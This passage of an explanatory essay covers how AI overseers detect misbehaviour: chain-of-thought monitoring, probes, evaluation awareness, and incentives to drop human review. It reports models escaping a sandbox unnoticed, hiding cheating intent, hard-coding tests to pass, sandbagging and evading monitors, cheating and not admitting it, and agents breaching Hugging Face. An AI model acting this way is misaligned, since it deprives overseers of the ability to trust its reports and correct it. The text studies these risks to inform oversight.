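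This is a strong result, but the network first has to learn from examples with known answers. These examples can come from a different set of questions, such as easier mathematics problems. However, the method worked less well when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also requires access to the teacher's internal activity, so it suits later steps in a chain better than the first, where the teacher is a person.

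Other experiments suggest that success depends heavily on the student's earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning with some rewards deliberately made wrong. Models with extensive earlier training in the subject could still improve. Others memorised the answers and did worse on new problems once at least half of the labels were wrong.

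The Llama models' reward rose similarly during training regardless of how many labels were wrong, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the problem. Rahman and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning was a better warning sign, because models that failed often reached the rewarded answer through steps that did not support it. A Llama model was able to learn from weak supervision when it was first trained on worked reasoning and more mathematical text.

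## Will overseers still be able to see what a system is doing?

Rahman and colleagues could use their models' written reasoning as a warning sign because it was in readable English. Nothing guaranteed this, and later models may reason in ways people can't read. Much of today's oversight depends on similarly convenient properties.

*Loss of Oversight* (2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines how long such properties are likely to last. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. They define oversight as detecting unwanted behaviour or properties, which is easier than supervising superhuman systems well enough to train them, but they still identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. AISI's *Will it become harder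 to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but that newer ones are not mature enough to replace them.

Taylor and colleagues are unsure about each of these pathways, but more confident about the overall direction. If five independent developments each had a 30 per cent chance of damaging oversight, the chance of at least one doing so would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

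More capable models would make several of the real pathways more likely at once, so the pathways are not independent. Compared with independent pathways, this lowers the chance of at least one problem but raises the chance that several occur together.

They also rate the likelihood and severity of each pathway. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that a problem reaches its stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI R&D. The highest severity rating means that the problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. The ratings cover only the period before full automation, so a low rating does not mean the risk is low for substantially superhuman systems.

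*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that AISI's pre-release tests of new models had since found many of the properties weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

### What actions show

The most basic evidence is what a system does, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. An observer who sees only actions can catch an agent that deletes a company's backups, because that is alarming whatever the reason. She may learn much less from seeing an agent remove 2,000 examples from a training set, since they could be duplicates or the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

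Taylor and colleagues treat monitoring of actions as necessary but not sufficient. Monitoring depends on harmful actions looking harmful to the observer. This becomes less likely as AI systems do work that people find harder to follow and get better at making harmful actions look routine.

AISI tested whether AI models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a system can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models had stayed below 15 per cent. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complex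 actions.

The experts disagree about whether developers can prevent harm by monitoring a system's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If this works, developers need less evidence in advance that the model itself is trustworthy. But someone has to notice a suspicious action while it can still be reversed. A company that discovers a year later that training examples are missing may already have trained several models without them.

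### Why hard problems force reasoning into text

An agent's chain of thought may reveal why it removed those examples. Taylor and colleagues consider this text the most informative evidence monitors currently have. Its value depends on its monitorability, which is how well an observer can use it to predict or detect the model's behaviour.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which produces text one token at a time. For each token, information passes through a stack of layers from first to last. In a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can't return directly to an earlier one. The model has to write it down as a token and read that token on the next pass. Any long enough series of steps that depend on one another must therefore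 go through the text.

Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model with 100 layers can perform at most one step per layer. It needs at least

1,000 / 100 = 10

passes, and has to write down an intermediate result between each pass and the next. A single token holds little information, so in practice the model would probably write far more than nine tokens. People have a similar limitation with long multiplication, which many can do on paper but not in their heads.

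None of this ensures that people can understand what the model writes. A model could in principle give words its own meanings, but models learn from human writing and tend to use language as people do. The text can also leave out something important, because a model might need to write out a complicated plan but not its reason for following the plan.

Models also write down thoughts when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Such remarks have helped researchers discover cheating and badly designed tests, but training could change the tendency to write them.

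Monitoring chains of thought is therefore most reliable against harms that require a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require such planning, especially those that involve avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. An agent with direct control of a power grid, however, might need only one short command to cause a blackout.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

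When explaining an answer, a model can omit the consideration that decided it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations labeled unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

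In a newer and more troubling result, AISI used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it was given only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning.

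In other tests, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they missed when they saw only actions. The danger is greatest when the actions look ordinary and the reasoning is the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes this case.

A developer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, then investigate whenever either raises an alarm. In AISI's simulation, this combination would have missed at most 19 per cent of violations, but it would have produced at least as many false alarms as either monitor alone.

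### How training can spoil the evidence

Penalising a model for writing that it intends to cheat can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. OpenAI found this in a study that The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reported in March 2025. Before the penalties, the model openly discussed its shortcuts. In one case, it made a function return "true" whatever the input, because the tests checked only whether the program finished successfully.

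As a precaution, developers therefore often reward only the result, not the chain of thought, and let the model write whatever helps it get there. A monitor may read the chain of thought, but its assessment does not affect the model's training.

This separation is hard to maintain. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same internal parameters often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may also make its reasoning more pleasant. People who see the reasoning may let it influence how they rate the answer. Length penalties can lead a model to leave out steps that an observer needs.

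Developers can also unintentionally select for models that cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model. Twenty cheat and mention it, five cheat without mentioning it, and 75 don't cheat. If the company discards every version whose reasoning mentions cheating, it keeps 80 that appear honest, including the five that cheat. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar pressure when developers repeatedly use chains of thought to find and repair flaws in their training tasks.

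A model's text may become unreadable even if training rewards only correct results. When training consisted almost entirely of human writing and human ratings, it strongly favored normal English. Training only for correct results removes much of that pressure, and earlier research found that language models trained this way could drift away from readable English.

Korbak and colleagues would accept some changes that make chains of thought harder to monitor. Rewarding sound reasoning steps, for example, might make a model behave much better, which could justify a small loss of monitorability. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

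### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning without text

In March 2026, OpenAI published reassuring evidence in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. One model used a forbidden word four more times after noticing its mistake.

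Six months later, the results were very different. In OpenAI's figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent. Very long reasoning is still difficult to control. According to 凤凰网, recent models struggle to keep omitting specified content over tens of thousands of words.

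When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform in tests without being caught and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk might be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

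OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves as intended more reliably. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor detects. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 per cent of cases, Sol would receive 80 flags. If Astra received 40, it could have misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or 100 times at half that rate.

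*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card that describes alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. But the passage also describes chains of thought as an important part of how OpenAI understands its models' misalignment. A less informative chain of thought therefore also weakens the evidence that a model is aligned.

Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning has grown quickly too. AISI found that it could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model computes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider range of tasks and suggests 15 to 40 minutes, with wide uncertainty. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers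 had predicted about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A change in architecture may be part of the explanation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes Astra as using recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one before the model writes a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example went through its layers twice per token, it could perform 200 steps per token and finish the 1,000 steps in five passes. If it went through them ten times, it could complete all 1,000 steps without writing down an intermediate result.

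OpenAI told Axios that Astra does not do its thinking in a hidden layer and that the company had not intended the model to write less (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, Astra is far from the ten-loop case, though a later model could loop more.

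In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) later found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without written text, as does making the underlying model better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, although the March study had found that one form of reinforcement learning reduced it. Pachocki and colleagues call the measurements of both abilities imperfect, but expect smarter models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that, in separate tests, models with more control were not always better at evading monitors.

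Experts interviewed by Taylor and colleagues disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in internal states will replace those that reason in text. One reason to expect this is that, as Understanding AI explains, 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate layers while needing less memory. But Astra still writes a chain of thought for harder problems, so the change may remain partial for some time. If hidden reasoning did take over, overseers would lose one of their strongest sources of evidence, even if developers never rewarded a model for hiding anything.

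Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher around the start of October. The three believe their concerns about monitorability contributed to their dismissal, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. In an open letter, they argued that companies relying on monitorability should not proceed with developments that reduce it further. This demand goes further than the 2025 paper, which allowed for trading some monitorability for better alignment.

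### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Before releasing a model, developers give it tasks on which it could misbehave and watch what it does. The results are useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test. It may not if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

AISI noted in May 2026 that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Exame reports an OpenAI study of six models from November 2026. In one test, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they did so in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes studied. In 96 per cent of runs in another test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

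The difference between tests and real use matters more than the high rates themselves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of test runs, developers will see misbehaviour in

0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent

of them. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real tasks, it will misbehave in

0.9 × 10 = 9 per cent

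of those. The test would understate the problem by more than a factor of four. Real models are unlikely to follow such a strict rule, and a written suspicion does not show that a model changed its behaviour.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading chains of thought. If models write less, the measured rate of evaluation awareness could fall even as they get better at recognising tests.

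The experts disagree about how much can be learned from honeypots, which are controlled scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. A model may behave well because it recognised the test, or badly because it treated an implausible scenario as fiction. Tests built from records of real work are harder to recognise, but ordinary work seldom offers the dangerous opportunities that developers most want to test.

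### Could interpretability compensate?

If models stop revealing their reasoning in text, overseers could try to read it from the internal calculations instead. Interpretability research studies these calculations. At each layer, a model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest tool, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

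score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Researchers choose a probe's weights using examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers. During use, a score above a set threshold raises an alarm. A probe takes little compute to run and can work even when the model writes nothing.

Companies are starting to use such tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an OpenAI system that uses probes as its first layer. AI reviewers then examine the model's reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether to involve a person.

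When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, this system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This was easier than detecting a new kind of incident, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. In September, though, the system flagged a different breach within 15 minutes, while a training run was still under way, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The account doesn't show how much the probes contributed and how much the reviewers who read text and actions did.

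Taylor and colleagues judge that interpretability is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Some commercial systems use simple probes, but researchers still use more advanced methods mainly in experimental audits. *Understanding AI* similarly concludes that research into models' inner workings has produced valuable insights but few practical ways to supervise models.

To build a probe, researchers also need to know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it, whereas someone reading a chain of thought may come across a plan that nobody anticipated. Jordan Taylor's personal view is that unwanted behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model has no internal awareness of it, as with some faults that appear only under particular conditions. The experts disagree about how much models use concepts that people don't have. Such concepts would be hard to label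 even if a probe could detect them.

### Memory and messages between agents

Most current agents keep their notes in text and send one another text messages. An investigator can read the notes an agent saved last week and see which other agent sent it the instruction to run a command. Much of what is known about the Hugging Face attack comes from such written records.

Future systems could store memories or exchange information as lists of numbers instead of text. These lists might hold more information than a short note, but investigators would need a reliable way to translate them. Without one, investigators could confirm that two agents had communicated and see what each did afterwards, but they couldn't tell what the agents had agreed.

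Systems might also keep learning after deployment by changing their parameters. Today, a company can test a model in January and run the same model in June. If the model changed after every working day, the January results would gradually stop applying to the system in use. The company could repeat the tests, but it might have to test thousands of copies every week, because each would have learned different things.

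### Can developers train models to be honest?

Developers could also train models to report their own misconduct, for example by rewarding a model for confessing that it took a shortcut, even if the shortcut itself earns no reward. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that asking a model follow-up questions, then giving the monitor the reasoning the model writes while answering them, made the model's behaviour easier to detect.

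Current models are often not forthcoming by default about what they have done. When AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

Many of the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought that, with enough effort, honesty training could become a central part of oversight as chains of thought become less informative. But most such methods are at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether the results would carry over from training to real use. Developers can reward a true confession only when they know what the model did, so they might plant 1,000 opportunities to cheat and train the model until it reports every shortcut it takes.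 The model might learn to confess whenever it cheats, or only in situations that resemble the planted ones. If it can recognise tests, it could learn the second rule and still receive full reward.

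## Why would a developer take people out of its research?

A developer needs people to design the tests and check the model's reports when it trains a model to report its own shortcuts. People also investigate alarms and read chains of thought, and research that depends on their verdict has to wait. As AI systems do everything else faster and more cheaply, the people who check the work account for a growing share of the delay and cost. A developer may then reduce their role even if it believes they do it well.

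### How review comes to set the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 20 days in which people review the results. If AI systems do everything except the review ten times as fast, the other 80 days shrink to eight and the project takes 28. In general, if human review takes a share s of the original time and AI speeds up the rest k times, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

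1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Here that is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. The factor stays below 1/s, or 5, however fast the AI systems become, because the 20 days of review remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

A rival that has AI systems do the review as well, also ten times as fast, finishes in ten days.

| AI speed-up | Project with human review | Project with AI review | Rival's advantage | Human review as a share of project time |
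|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 days | 50 days | 1.2 times as fast | 33% |
| 10 times | 28 days | 10 days | 2.8 times as fast | 71% |
| 100 times | 20.8 days | 1 day | 20.8 times as fast | 96% |

The reviewers do the same work in every row. A company could promise to keep human review at a time when review slows it by a sixth, and find a few years later that keeping the promise slows it by 95 per cent.

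The formula assumes that the review takes a fixed amount of time and that no other work happens during it. If reviewers can divide the work, doubling their number cuts the review to ten days and the project to 18 days. Agents can also start the next project while they wait, though they may then build on a result that turns out to be wrong.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. It warns that review will hold back AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

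An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter Anthropic's codebase. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so the result is good evidence that an AI reviewer adds something to human review, but little evidence of what would happen if it replaced human review.

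### Do AI researchers replace people or make them more valuable?

Whether a developer wants to keep its researchers also depends on what they add to the work of its AI systems. Economists study such questions with production functions, which are formulas that give output from the amounts of each input. One common type is

Y = (a·H^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is research output, H is human labour, L is AI labour and a is the weight of human labour. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, describes how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. At ρ = 1, a fixed number of AI hours can always replace an hour of human work. When ρ is negative, each kind of labour needs the other, as lorries need drivers.

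This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how strongly a developer shifts from one kind of labour to the other when their relative cost changes. It is the same for any mix of people and AI.

If each kind of labour earns what its last unit adds to output, the ratio of the human share to the AI share of output value is

a/(1 − a) × (H/L)^ρ.

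Suppose a = 0.5 and a developer starts with equal amounts of human and AI labour, then increases its AI labour 100-fold while keeping the same number of people.

| Substitution | Output compared with the start | Human share of output value | Output lost if half the people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (ρ = 0.5) | 30 times | 9% | 5% |
| Intermediate (ρ close to 0) | 10 times | 50% | 29% |
| Hard (ρ = −0.5) | 3.3 times | 91% | 47% |

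The developer could dismiss half its researchers with little effect if AI could easily substitute for them. If substitution is hard, people become valuable because they limit output, which could then never grow more than fourfold, however much AI labour the developer added.

But valuable researchers aren't necessarily overseers. The formula includes only what people add to research output, so a reviewer who prevents harm to outsiders adds nothing to Y. If people are scarce because they are best at choosing experiments, every hour they spend reading agent logs takes time away from that. The developer would then have good reason to keep them but give them as little checking as possible.

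Using the formula therefore requires an estimate of ρ, but most of the available evidence is about related quantities. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, examined how well coding can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every unit of other research needed a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double the time they spent on other research, so they would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code rules this case out. If σ were 0.5, AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast to produce that increase, and researchers would now spend only 17 per cent of their time on coding. Kwa considers anything more extreme implausible and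 concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

In the formula above, this would mean ρ is at least −1, a range that includes all three rows of the table. The estimate also counts a line of AI-written code as equal to a line from before 2025, though AI may write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether research labour can replace the computing power used for experiments. It cites a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu that tried to measure this and reached no firm conclusion. As a cheap alternative to experiments, the paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A laboratory could ask the same question about its people and its agents.

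A developer's reasons would probably differ between tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. This is mildly reassuring, because developers would then remove people first from work that automatic tests can check.

The answer could also change quickly. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals, but a smaller one in choosing the next step of an investigation. In April 2026, when a researcher had taken a detour, another Claude model judged Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Where the researcher's choice was already strong, Claude models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If people's judgement limits the rest of the research, a developer has a strong incentive to automate it.

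### The developer pays and others benefit

A developer may do too little human review even if it knows exactly how much harm the review prevents, because others may bear most of that harm. Suppose reviewing a training run costs £10 million in wages and delay, and lowers the chance of a £2 billion accident by two percentage points. The review prevents £40 million of expected harm. But if customers, other companies and the public would bear 90 per cent of the damage, the review saves the developer only £4 million, which is £6 million less than it costs.

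Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. In this example, review becomes profitable once the developer bears a quarter of the damage, so stricter liability could solve the problem.

Liability works less well for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth £50 billion that causes £1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 5 per cent of it. Review matters most for these accidents, but liability gives companies the weakest incentive to do it, relative to the harm.

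### When two developers race

Competition gives a developer another reason to take people out of its research. Suppose two equally capable developers each decide whether to keep human review. Keeping it lowers a developer's payoff by 2 points. If only one of them skips it, that developer gains a lead worth 6 points and the other loses 6 points.

Skipping review also makes an accident more likely. An accident at either developer would hurt both, for instance if governments restricted AI or customers stopped trusting it. The expected harm to each developer is 4 points if one skips review and 7 if both do.

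| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −12, B: 2 |
| A skips | A: 2, B: −12 | A: −7, B: −7 |

A does better by skipping review whether B reviews (2 points instead of −2) or skips (−7 instead of −12). B faces the same choice, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma where both skip and get −7, although both would have preferred the −2 they would get if both reviewed.

Now suppose accidents would hurt the developers more, so that the expected harm to each developer is 10 points if one skips and 12 if both do.

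| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −18, B: −4 |
| A skips | A: −4, B: −18 | A: −12, B: −12 |

Each developer now does best by matching its rival. If the rival reviews, reviewing gives −2 and skipping gives −4. If the rival skips, reviewing gives −18 and skipping gives −12. It is therefore stable for both to review or for both to skip, which game theorists call an assurance game. With these numbers, A should review only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that B will.

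More generally, mutual caution is stable when

h ≥ c + g,

where h is the expected harm to a developer if it alone skips review, c is the cost of review and g is the value of the lead. In the first table h is 4 and in the second it is 10, while c + g is 8 in both.

Faster AI systems raise g, because human review then slows a developer down more. If g rose from 6 to 9 in the second example, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither developer had become more reckless.

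Repeated play can encourage caution, because a developer that skips review may prompt its rival to do the same. Suppose the points in the prisoner's dilemma above are monthly payoffs. Compared with mutual caution, a developer that secretly skips review gains 4 points a month until its rival notices, then loses 5 points a month if both skip it. In a three-year race, the developer comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than 20 months. But if a few months' lead is enough to win the race, the threat of later retaliation hardly matters.

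Neither table includes harm to anyone other than the two developers. If the developers lose less from accidents than from review, both may be content to skip review, and only the public has a reason to object.

Anthropic similarly says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way everyone could verify. It argues that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which developer leads, and that a developer that secretly continued during a joint pause could take the lead. This position resembles that of a developer in an assurance game that is not yet sure enough that its rivals would also pause. The offer requires little of Anthropic for now, because the verification system it depends on does not exist.

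### What the laboratories report

Nearly all the evidence on how far developers have automated their research comes from the developers themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers now direct and review the work instead of typing the code. Anthropic says the amount of code per engineer has risen eightfold, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

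In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

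Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

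Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to assess AI work carries its own risk. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter is probably too large to be a measurement artefact, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

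A second automatic system reads transcripts afterwards. It flags around 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which would imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would then see about one in one to two million transcripts through this channel.

Anthropic has people examine one in 2,000 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or 50 in total. If a person needed ten minutes for each transcript, reading all of them would take more than 400 full-time employees, so a developer might prefer automatic monitoring. Engineers at Anthropic also provide oversight by supervising the agents they set to work themselves.

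Anthropic also disclosed that in one week of July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that it considers computing power an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

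A figure from OpenAI points in the same direction. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 statement that the share of research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less, and the low starting point partly explains the large multiple.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Those figures include salespeople and predate most of the recent rise in AI-led work. Still, they show that a company can take people out of its research while its total staff grows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests tracking how researchers spend their time as well as how many there are, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

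### From one laboratory to the whole economy

The same incentives may also operate outside AI companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI systems, and possibly to become unable to compete.

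Companies have several other incentives to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers pay social security contributions on wages and must follow labour law, but few equivalent costs or restrictions apply to AI. People and companies may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace.

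Kulveit and colleagues believe these changes would matter so much because economies and states serve people partly out of necessity. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. A strike or a boycott can hurt a company, and a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence even if their legal rights stayed the same.

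The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this. A company's systems might do what the company intends while the market as a whole rewards outcomes most people dislike.

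Researchers who disagree with a laboratory's decision can argue, refuse or resign, and a company that needs them has to take this into account. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that public anxiety grew in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A laboratory with a handful of people and many thousands of agents would have fewer employees who could object or resign. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that very few people, with limited checks on them, could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities.

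The argument is weaker where all competitors face the same rules. If every airline must carry two pilots, no airline loses business by carrying the second. People also still have political power over AI companies. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies also try to shape such rules, but they are far from certain to succeed everywhere.

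People can also hand over work without losing influence. A shop owner who hires a good manager may get more of what she wants, because she can judge the results and dismiss him. That no longer holds if she can't tell whether the shop is doing well, or if every available manager has the same faults. How quickly people lose influence therefore depends partly on whether the other forms of oversight still work.

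The least certain step is the claim that oversight puts a company at a serious disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how large that disadvantage is. In the 100-day project, the rival's advantage ranged from 1.2 to almost 21 times, depending only on how fast the AI systems were.

### How strong is the pressure so far?

Speeding up labour does not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI research is proportional to

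(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If two developers have the same computing power and one has labour that works 2.8 times as fast, its research moves

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

times as fast. This is still a large advantage, but much smaller than the labour figures suggest.

The formula may also explain why Anthropic's overall progress has sped up less than its coding. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have made its researchers roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times as productive, which would make research at most about 1.8 times as fast. In April 2026, the company described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its August risk report, it again said that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*,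 Todd similarly judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

A small lead might also keep growing, because better AI systems can help develop still better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even without more people or computing power. A developer that removed its reviewers a few months before its rivals did might then never lose its lead.

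Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this feedback by multiplying three quantities:

1. The first is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
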